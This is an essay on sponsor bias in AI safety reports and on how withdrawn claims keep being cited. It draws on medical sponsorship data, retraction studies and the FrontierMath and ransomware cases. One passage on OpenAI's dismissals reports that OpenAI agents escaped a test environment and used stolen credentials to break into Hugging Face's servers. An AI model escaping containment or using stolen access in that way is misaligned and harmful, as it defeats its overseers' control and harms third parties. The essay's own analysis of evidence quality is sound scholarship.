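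In its statement, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. It kept working with OpenAI, which had commissioned a harder set of problems. Our World in Data still publishes FrontierMath scores, with a note that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that its models are among those tested. Epoch could have included a similar one-sentence disclosure in November 2024 if its contract had allowed it.

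### What sponsorship does in medicine

Two cases can't show how much difference sponsors usually make. Medicine has much better data, because drug companies have paid for thousands of studies of their own products and other people have often studied similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

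Their main measure was the risk ratio, which is the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
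| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work and low on conclusions.

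More surprisingly, the last two rows show that sponsored studies were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment), and that the review found no difference in several other standard sources of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks on a study's quality miss whatever makes sponsored results more favourable. They noted in Medical Xpress (2017) that a sponsor can influence a study in other ways, including the choice of question, the data analysis and the presentation of the conclusions.

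A reporting checklist such as STREAM wouldn't catch this kind of influence either, because a developer can follow the checklist and still choose a test likely to make its model look safe. The lower agreement between results and conclusions also resembles the problem in the ransomware paper, whose summary claimed much more than its count supported. Readers with little time often read only the summary, so a sponsor may gain more from influencing it than from influencing the data.

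The ratios don't carry over to AI safety. Drug trials follow written protocols, and regulators inspect many of them, while a company can write a threat report however it likes. That would suggest a larger bias in AI reports. But some of the gap in medicine may arise because companies pay for large trials mainly when they expect a drug to work. There is also no large set of independent AI safety reports on the same questions to compare with the companies' own. The medical evidence makes the second premise credible in general, but nobody can use it to calculate how far to discount a particular system card.

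### How much to discount a report

Critics of this argument often object, correctly, that a motive doesn't show a claim to be false. In the medical figures, even if bias caused the entire excess of favourable results, about four-fifths of the favourable sponsored results would presumably have been favourable anyway (1 ÷ 1.27 is 0.79), so a reader who rejected all of them would be wrong much more often than right.

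Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows what a motive does change. If $T$ means that a claim is true, $F$ that it is false and $R$ that someone publishes a report supporting it, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(F \mid R)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid F)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the report supports the claim. Suppose that a reader initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and that an independent group would publish a supporting report 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The fraction is 9, and the report should raise the reader's estimate to 69%.

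Now suppose the report comes from a company that sells a related product and would publish it 95% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The fraction is 1.9, so the estimate rises only to 32%. (I made up these percentages, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.) If the company would publish the same report whether or not the claim was true, the fraction is 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%.

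A report by a publisher with a stake in the claim can therefore be worthless as testimony, but it isn't normally evidence that the claim is false. The formula also gives extra weight to statements that hurt the publisher. METR's correction lowered its own headline figures for the strongest models, and an organisation that wanted to exaggerate would probably not have published it.

This calculation only helps a reader decide how much to trust the publisher's word. A reader who can examine the evidence should do that instead. For example, someone who has added up the ransomware groups doesn't need to guess at Safe Security's motives to judge its claim.

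### Gains from alarm and from reassurance

Financial interests are harder to predict in AI safety than in the drug industry. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, but in AI safety the same kind of organisation can gain from frightening people or from calming them down.

Security companies mostly gain from alarm. Gooding gives another example from October 2025, a survey of 1,100 security leaders sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike. In it, 38% of chief information security officers named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, but the survey contained no evidence of such attacks. Surveys like this can become circular if vendors' reports spread the fear that the next survey measures. Gooding isn't neutral, because she works for Socket, which also sells security software. But her claim about the CISA advisories is easy to check because they are public.

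News outlets also gain from alarming claims. TechRadar reported the ransomware figure uncritically, then covered the backlash. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the second story, by the same journalist, didn't mention the first. The first story had no update or link to the second.

AI developers can gain from making their models look dangerous or safe. A report about a model's dangerous abilities also shows customers and investors that the model is powerful, and a report about attacks the company foiled advertises its vigilance. But a developer that wants to release a model needs regulators and the public to believe that the model is safe enough. Anthropic overstated the threat when it misstated the speed of the spies' requests, but its public wording about the pace of its own research was reassuring.

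This flexibility is a problem for people who discount reports because the publisher has an interest in the conclusion. If a critic can explain an alarming report by a wish for attention and a reassuring one by a wish to avoid regulation, the explanation fits any report and can't predict what one will conclude. Before reading the conclusion, the critic should identify the decision that the report is meant to affect, such as a purchase, an investment or a new rule, and work out which answer would help the publisher. This is easy for Safe Security's report, which recommended the kind of product the company sold. For a general essay on AI risk by a developer's chief executive, it might be impossible to tell which conclusion would help the developer.

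Non-profits have this problem too, because their funders have opinions. A donor who believes that AI could wipe out humanity will probably fund researchers who take that danger seriously, and one who dismisses the danger will fund others. If funders choose people who already agree with them, the literature as a whole can lean in one direction even if every report is honest. When Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily, his views could have affected which questions researchers studied even if he never asked to see a draft.

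Donors' influence through grants is harder to detect than a vendor's influence, and I know of no study that has measured it in AI safety. A conflict-of-interest statement wouldn't reveal it, because each grant looks ordinary by itself. The best protection is probably for donors with different views to fund work on the same question.

### Who pays evaluators

An evaluator's funding matters most when its reports are the only outside check on a company. The table compares three arrangements.

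| Work | Who paid | What a company controlled | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ransomware paper from MIT Sloan's programme | A consortium that companies pay to join; Safe Security reportedly funded the collaboration | Two of the four authors were its employees | The authors' jobs, but nothing about funding |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI owned the problems and could delay the disclosure of its name | OpenAI's role, but only after the launch |
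| METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR did the work without pay | Anthropic controlled access and could review and edit the summary | That the work was unpaid, and what Anthropic could change |

METR's arrangement gives a developer the least financial influence, because METR has no fee to lose if it annoys the developer. An evaluator that refuses fees still has to pay its staff, so it depends more on donors, who may also have strong views about AI. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't need private donors, but ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country.

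Company funding can support work on a scale that donors might not, and OpenAI also gave Epoch AI technical help. Epoch had approached several potential funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. A ban on company money might have meant no FrontierMath, or a much smaller one. Epoch's new rule of disclosing the sponsor and its data access from the start would have prevented most of the harm while letting Epoch keep the money.

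Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Readers can trust the findings less, but as the medical figures show, they may not know how much less. RAND's practice of asking reviewers to look for the effects of a declared conflict is more useful, because reviewers can sometimes recommend a change before publication. It would also help if the contract guaranteed that the evaluator can publish bad results and choose its own test questions, since a sponsor has the most reason to influence these decisions.

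### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on a company's employees being willing to answer their questions, and those employees depend on the company for their salaries. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including its main technical contact with METR.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two of the fired researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was also METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the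 safety team.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In a public statement on 9 October, it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations. It said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it didn't connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It did not disclose what the three allegedly did.

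*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the researchers' side, which they gave in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also denied that they had leaked concerns to a news site about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

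Both accounts could be partly true. A company can reasonably limit what its staff send to an evaluator, and someone can break such a rule in good faith. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, which rule applied and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar breaches. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for keeping this confidential. The researchers also have an interest in how people see the dismissals, since their reputations and future jobs depend on it.

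The dismissals can affect how other employees behave, whoever is right. Someone at OpenAI who gets a question from METR now knows that the last technical contact lost his job and blames his communication with METR for it, so the safe response is to say as little as possible. The three researchers feared that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with METR or limiting evaluators' access.

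This could make errors harder to find. METR had seen private evidence, and only because of that could it question Anthropic's wording about its research pace. If employees had been too nervous to discuss that evidence, METR might have published a milder review, and readers could not have known what was missing. OpenAI could reduce the problem without discussing the three researchers, by publishing rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

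### When reputation rewards correction

Correcting a mistake can be rational for a publisher that expects to issue more reports, because it needs people to believe the next one. This holds even if the publisher loses something by admitting the mistake, as the argument for discounting reports from publishers with a stake in the results assumes. Epoch depends on the trust of the mathematicians who write its problems and the readers who use its scores, so hiding its contract any longer could have hurt it more than the apology did.

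Reputational pressure also led MIT Sloan to act, although slowly and incompletely. The ransomware paper had been available for more than six months when Beaumont and Hutchins publicly criticized it, and it was offline within days. Public embarrassment got the paper taken down without an editor or a lawsuit, but it didn't produce a clear statement of what was wrong.

Organisations have less financial incentive to avoid or correct errors when the people who notice them aren't customers or donors. Beaumont and his followers may trust Safe Security less, but a company director who saw the 80% figure in the news could buy Safe Security's software without hearing of them. An organisation whose customers or donors are also its best-informed readers could lose much more income from an error.

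Reputation also depends on critics who can speak without much risk to themselves. Beaumont could mock the ransomware paper publicly because he didn't need a grant from MIT or data from Safe Security. In AI safety, many of the people best able to find a mistake work for the companies, hope to evaluate their models, or apply to the same few donors as the author. They may still speak up, as METR has done, but they risk more than Beaumont did.

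## How withdrawn and corrected claims go on being cited

When a publisher withdraws a claim, texts that already repeat it stay unchanged, and new ones may repeat it too. Citation persistence means that people keep citing a claim as sound after its publisher has corrected or withdrawn it.

Many later citations of a withdrawn claim don't present it as sound, and these are harmless or even useful. Someone who reviews all the trials of a drug has to list the retracted ones and explain why they don't count. TechRadar (2025) printed the 80.83% ransomware figure again on 5 November, but only to report that MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper. A bare count of citations mixes these cases with the ones that mislead people. For example, The Lancet fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism in 2010. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles*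 (2020) shows that citations of Wakefield's paper rose steadily for 20 years, but that the share acknowledging the retraction also rose.

### Measurements from journals

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) was the first study of a whole database to examine what authors write when they cite retracted work. Hsiao and Schneider searched about two million open-access articles for passages citing any of 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They counted a passage as late only if the citing article came out after the calendar year of the retraction, so that its authors had a fair chance of learning about it. They found 13,252 late passages.

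Hsiao and Schneider then looked for signs that the citing authors knew of the retraction. They searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr". They also looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the hits by hand. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

The other 94.6% is best read as the share of passages that gave readers no warning, not the share that relied on bad findings. Only about 5% of the late passages were in methods sections, where authors usually describe what they have borrowed, and many of the rest may have been passing mentions. A keyword search would also miss a passage that called a paper "discredited". Of the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction, 20 still used something from the retracted paper.

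Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years afterwards. Their citations fell by nearly two-thirds relative to similar papers, but they still received about two each in that second year.

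Citation after retraction varies a lot between papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation that came a year or more after retraction. The median was one citation, while one paper received more than a quarter of the total. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that about 70% of retracted papers in one branch of medicine were cited after retraction. Warnings to readers seem no more common in the humanities, where, according to *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021), 2.25% of the works that cited a retracted item in or after the year of its retraction mentioned the retraction.

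Citations seem more likely to acknowledge a retraction when it is well publicized. Hsiao and Schneider cite earlier work which found that 38% of citations of Wakefield's paper between 2005 and 2010 acknowledged its retraction, as did 72% between 2011 and 2018. For two retracted papers on Covid-19, the share was 47.5%. Few corrections to AI safety reports will be that well known, so the 5% figure is probably a more realistic guide, although nobody has measured the share for this literature.

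### How an old claim gets into a new text

There are several ways for a careful author to cite a retracted paper by accident:

1. The author saved the PDF before the retraction. Nothing on the publisher's website can change that file.
2. The author finds an unmarked copy. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* checked 120 such papers, and for 22 of them found no public version with a clear label. Databases vary as well. In a comparison that Hsiao and Schneider cite, PubMed labelled all 150 of the retracted papers tested and another medical database, CINAHL, labelled none.
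3. The author takes the claim from someone else's summary, perhaps copying the reference along with it. One group of researchers followed a single retracted paper through 161 articles that cited its citers, and found 23 that relied on its contents without citing it at all.
4. The publisher of the new text doesn't check the references.

*Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where most of the harm came through summaries. A fraudulent trial had reported that two blood-pressure drugs worked better together than either did alone, and the combination put hundreds of thousands of people at risk of life-threatening side effects. The Lancet retracted the trial in 2009, but a one-page summary for American family doctors stayed near the top of search results without mentioning the retraction. In 2014 a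 Cochrane review used the trial's data, also without mentioning the retraction, and British and Australian clinical guidelines then drew on the review. If reviewers as careful as Cochrane's can miss a retraction, a busy official can hardly be blamed for missing the withdrawal of a think-tank report.

Withdrawals are harder to track in grey literature than in journals. A journal article normally has a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's current page even if the page moves. Other services can use the DOI to attach a retraction to the right paper, which lets reference managers such as Zotero warn a user who saved the paper years ago. A report often has only a web address and a file name. If its publisher withdraws it, Zotero usually can't warn users, because there is no entry in a retraction database and no feed of notices for it to read.

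Secondary sources are also a bigger problem, since many people learn about a report from a news story or blog post and never open the report itself. Reformers have mostly focused on other kinds of publications. Schneider and colleagues' recommendations exclude preprints and other items that don't lead to a final published version.

Grey literature published as a web page, as Anthropic's blog post on the espionage campaign was, has the advantage that anyone who follows a link to it gets the corrected text at once. A PDF saved before the correction still contains the error.

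### AI models as readers

Language models, like people working from old saved PDFs, can miss retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without access to the internet. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, they wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. In a test on 34,070 sound articles, they wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times. So if one of these models reports a retraction, it is worth looking up, but if it reports none, that is very weak evidence that the article has not been retracted. Thelwall expects models to do better when they check online.

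Gracia estimated that one public collection of scientific papers for training AI contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers he searched for, roughly a third. For 79% of the 12,200, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

Gracia's other measurements are closer to grey literature, because they concern official texts that no journal published. The European Union issues formal corrections to its laws. In a legal dataset used for training, Gracia could test 2,082 passages with a known error, and 1,989 of them (95.5%) still had the wrong wording. For example, the French text of one directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, when it should have said two. Many of the errors were less serious. Of 100 drawn at random, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. The number drops to 20 without scope,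 which is a debatable category.

He then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections. More than half of the answers gave neither version. Of the rest, 45% gave the wrong one, about what guessing would produce. Showing the models both passages side by side barely helped. But when he labelled the passages as original and correction, with dates, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time.

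That test was easy, as Gracia admits, because the label nearly gave away the answer. He also did not show that the models' mistakes came from the datasets he examined. He co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools. A single AI model did nearly all the reading and judging for the study, and several of its accuracy checks failed, though to his credit he lists the failures. Still, it makes sense that a model can't prefer a correction unless it is told which text is the correction.

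### The ransomware figure after its withdrawal

MIT Sloan had withdrawn its 80% ransomware figure by 31 October 2025, but the figure had already spread widely. That September, it was repeated by Sivesind, Çelebi (2025) in *MIT Sloan*, Rosenquist (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, and the investment magazine Mugglehead in *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*. TechRadar's undated story, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, also appeared before the withdrawal.

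| Date | Who repeated the figure | How they put it | Before or after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | TechRadar | 80% of attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" | Before |
| 11 September 2025 | Çelebi | "80% of ransomware attacks use AI" | Before |
| 11 September 2025 | Sivesind | 80.83% of incidents "were powered by AI" | Before |
| September 2025 | Rosenquist | Adversaries "used AI 80.8% of the time" | Before |
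| About September 2025 | Mugglehead | Eight out of ten recent attacks "are AI-powered" | Before |
| Early November 2025 | Techzine | Reported the withdrawal and the criticism | After |
| 5 November 2025 | TechRadar | Reported the withdrawal and the criticism | After |

These examples can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many pages repeated the figure in total. Among them, the articles that treat the figure as sound all date from before the withdrawal, and the later ones cite it to criticise it. A search found no article published after October 2025 that repeats the figure as fact, but the search was too short to rule one out.

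Old articles still repeat the withdrawn claim. Mugglehead's story was still up on 22 July 2026, almost nine months after the withdrawal, with the same headline. A copy of Sivesind's article from the same month had no correction either. Neither writer was wrong to cite a paper that was available at the time, and small outlets rarely revisit old stories. But a reader who arrives from a search engine sees MIT's name and a precise percentage, and has no reason to look further.

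Rosenquist also went further than the paper's results section by writing that the groups had used AI in the attacks themselves and by describing the 2,811 cases as "investigated". Readers of his post would have to open the paper to see the difference, but he linked directly to a PDF that MIT Sloan later took down.

Newer statistics that resemble the withdrawn one should not count as evidence that it is still being cited. In July 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reported on a survey of organisations that had suffered attacks. In October, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). Nothing connects either number to the withdrawn paper. Criminals may well use AI much more now than they did in 2024, so the old figure could come to look correct, although its method would be no sounder. The more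 likely danger is that someone will compare the old 80% with the new 84% and call the difference a trend.

### The request rate after its correction

Much less is known about how far the phrase "thousands of requests per second" spread before Anthropic corrected it, the day after publication, or whether people still use it. The only dated example is Fortune's story of 14 November 2025, which already had the new wording.

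The old phrase would be hard to trace. If a writer shortened it to "thousands of requests", the result would be accurate, and the corrected wording could be shortened the same way. Anyone searching for the error would have to look for the exact old phrase on pages dated after 14 November and exclude those that quote it to point out the mistake. Writers who worked from another outlet's story of 13 November are the most likely to repeat it, since anyone who opened Anthropic's post later would have seen the corrected text.

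### Citations that lead to weak evidence

A claim can also spread without adequate support when nobody has withdrawn anything. One author writes that something "could" happen, the next cites this as evidence that it can, and after a few rounds several references all lead back to the same small study. The ransomware paper had a simple version of this fault, since the government advisories cited beside its counts don't mention AI. No retraction database would catch this, because the advisories are sound but don't support the claim.

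The best-known audit of such a citation chain in AI safety is *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), posted on LessWrong in November. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI paper, had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological weapons in the paper to see whether the sources showed that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker more help than the internet already does.

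Some of the sources were only background. Others were statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's were the best evidence, although no outsider could see the data behind them. One source was an overview whose author called it an open question whether chatbots teach such things better than search engines. That left one experiment, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots. It had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't answer 1a3orn's question. The GovAI paper cited this experiment twice, and also cited the overview and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, which both cited it too. Several of the paper's footnotes therefore led back to the same experiment.

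1a3orn also pointed out that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, and suggested that Open Philanthropy might have got the conclusions it wanted. One commenter objected that its grantees choose their own projects, and another that the charity had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn had cited for the opposite view.

The more damaging objection was that the GovAI paper concerned future models. It did not recommend banning existing models, and its authors stated in a footnote that they were not claiming these were already too risky. Evidence that the chatbots of 2023 were not much help does little to answer a warning about later models. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to this distinction in the post, but complained that the paper described dangers in the distant future while recommending policy for the present.

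An author of a second, similar experiment from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also joined the discussion, and accepted that a comparison group using Google would have made the study considerably more rigorous and that the study did not show that current models increased the risk. The author still thought future models would, because a model can act as a cheap expert tutor. Neither side changed its view much, but they now agreed on which experiment was missing.

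Other researchers have since tested whether a language model gives people an advantage over using the internet alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early attempts. RAND compared teams that had a language model and the internet with teams that had only the internet, using 45 participants, and OpenAI ran a similar study with 100. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model.

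Two larger or longer studies, both using models from around mid-2025, appeared in February 2026 and appear at first to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Several of its authors work at SecureBio, whose earlier study lacked such a comparison group.

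In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further in most of the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis suggested a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

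The most likely explanation is that answering questions and doing laboratory work are different skills, and that models in 2025 helped a lot with answering questions but only a little with laboratory work. A policy paper could accurately cite either study if it said which kind of task it meant. Both studies are also more than a year behind the best models, so citing Hong and colleagues as proof that AI doesn't help would soon have the same weakness as the citations 1a3orn criticised.

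### What might help

Giving every report a DOI is cheap, and the other automatic remedies mostly depend on it, but it only helps if the publisher also registers the correction or withdrawal. Even an accurate record doesn't stop people from citing retracted work. OpenAlex, the research index, correctly marked 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted, but more than half of the sample had late citations. The information evidently didn't reach many authors while they were writing.

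A notice at the report's old address reaches people who follow links and may also reach AI models that search the web. It should include the old claim, since a writer who has only the number will search for the number. Without such a notice for the ransomware figure, a model that looks it up could find several articles repeating it and treat it as well supported. Gracia's labelled test suggests that a dated notice identifying the correct version would be enough for a capable model that sees it.

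Automatic checks happen after someone has written the reference list. Schneider and colleagues list several tools that compare references with retraction records, including one that follows the references of references three levels deep. Another, the Feet of Clay Detector, finds published articles that cite retracted ones, and its creator has posted public comments on more than 1,700 of the articles it found.

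These checks can identify papers that deserve a second look, but they are a poor basis for judging whether a paper is sound. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers for almost three years. Journals later retracted 0.27% of those with one reference to a retracted paper, compared with 0.035% of those with none. Among papers from the same journal and year, the retraction rate was still about three times as high for those with such a reference. But more than 99% of the flagged papers were not retracted, and 84% of the papers that were retracted had no such reference. Think tanks could run the same software on their drafts today. It would catch references to retracted journal articles but miss references to withdrawn reports until someone keeps a record of them. It would also have missed the problem in the GovAI paper, which could only be found by reading the sources.

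Telling known citers directly about a correction or retraction suits grey literature better than journals. A famous retracted article may have hundreds of citers, but the publisher of a report can often find the main ones with a search engine in an afternoon. MIT did something similar for the Toner-Rodgers preprint when it wrote to the journal considering the paper as well as to arXiv. For the ransomware paper, five emails would have covered every uncritical article in the table.

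Some recipients would ignore the message, and a busy editor may not want to reopen an old story. The sender also has to be willing to say what was wrong. An editor who received only MIT Sloan's vague note by email could reasonably have left the headline alone and waited for the new version.
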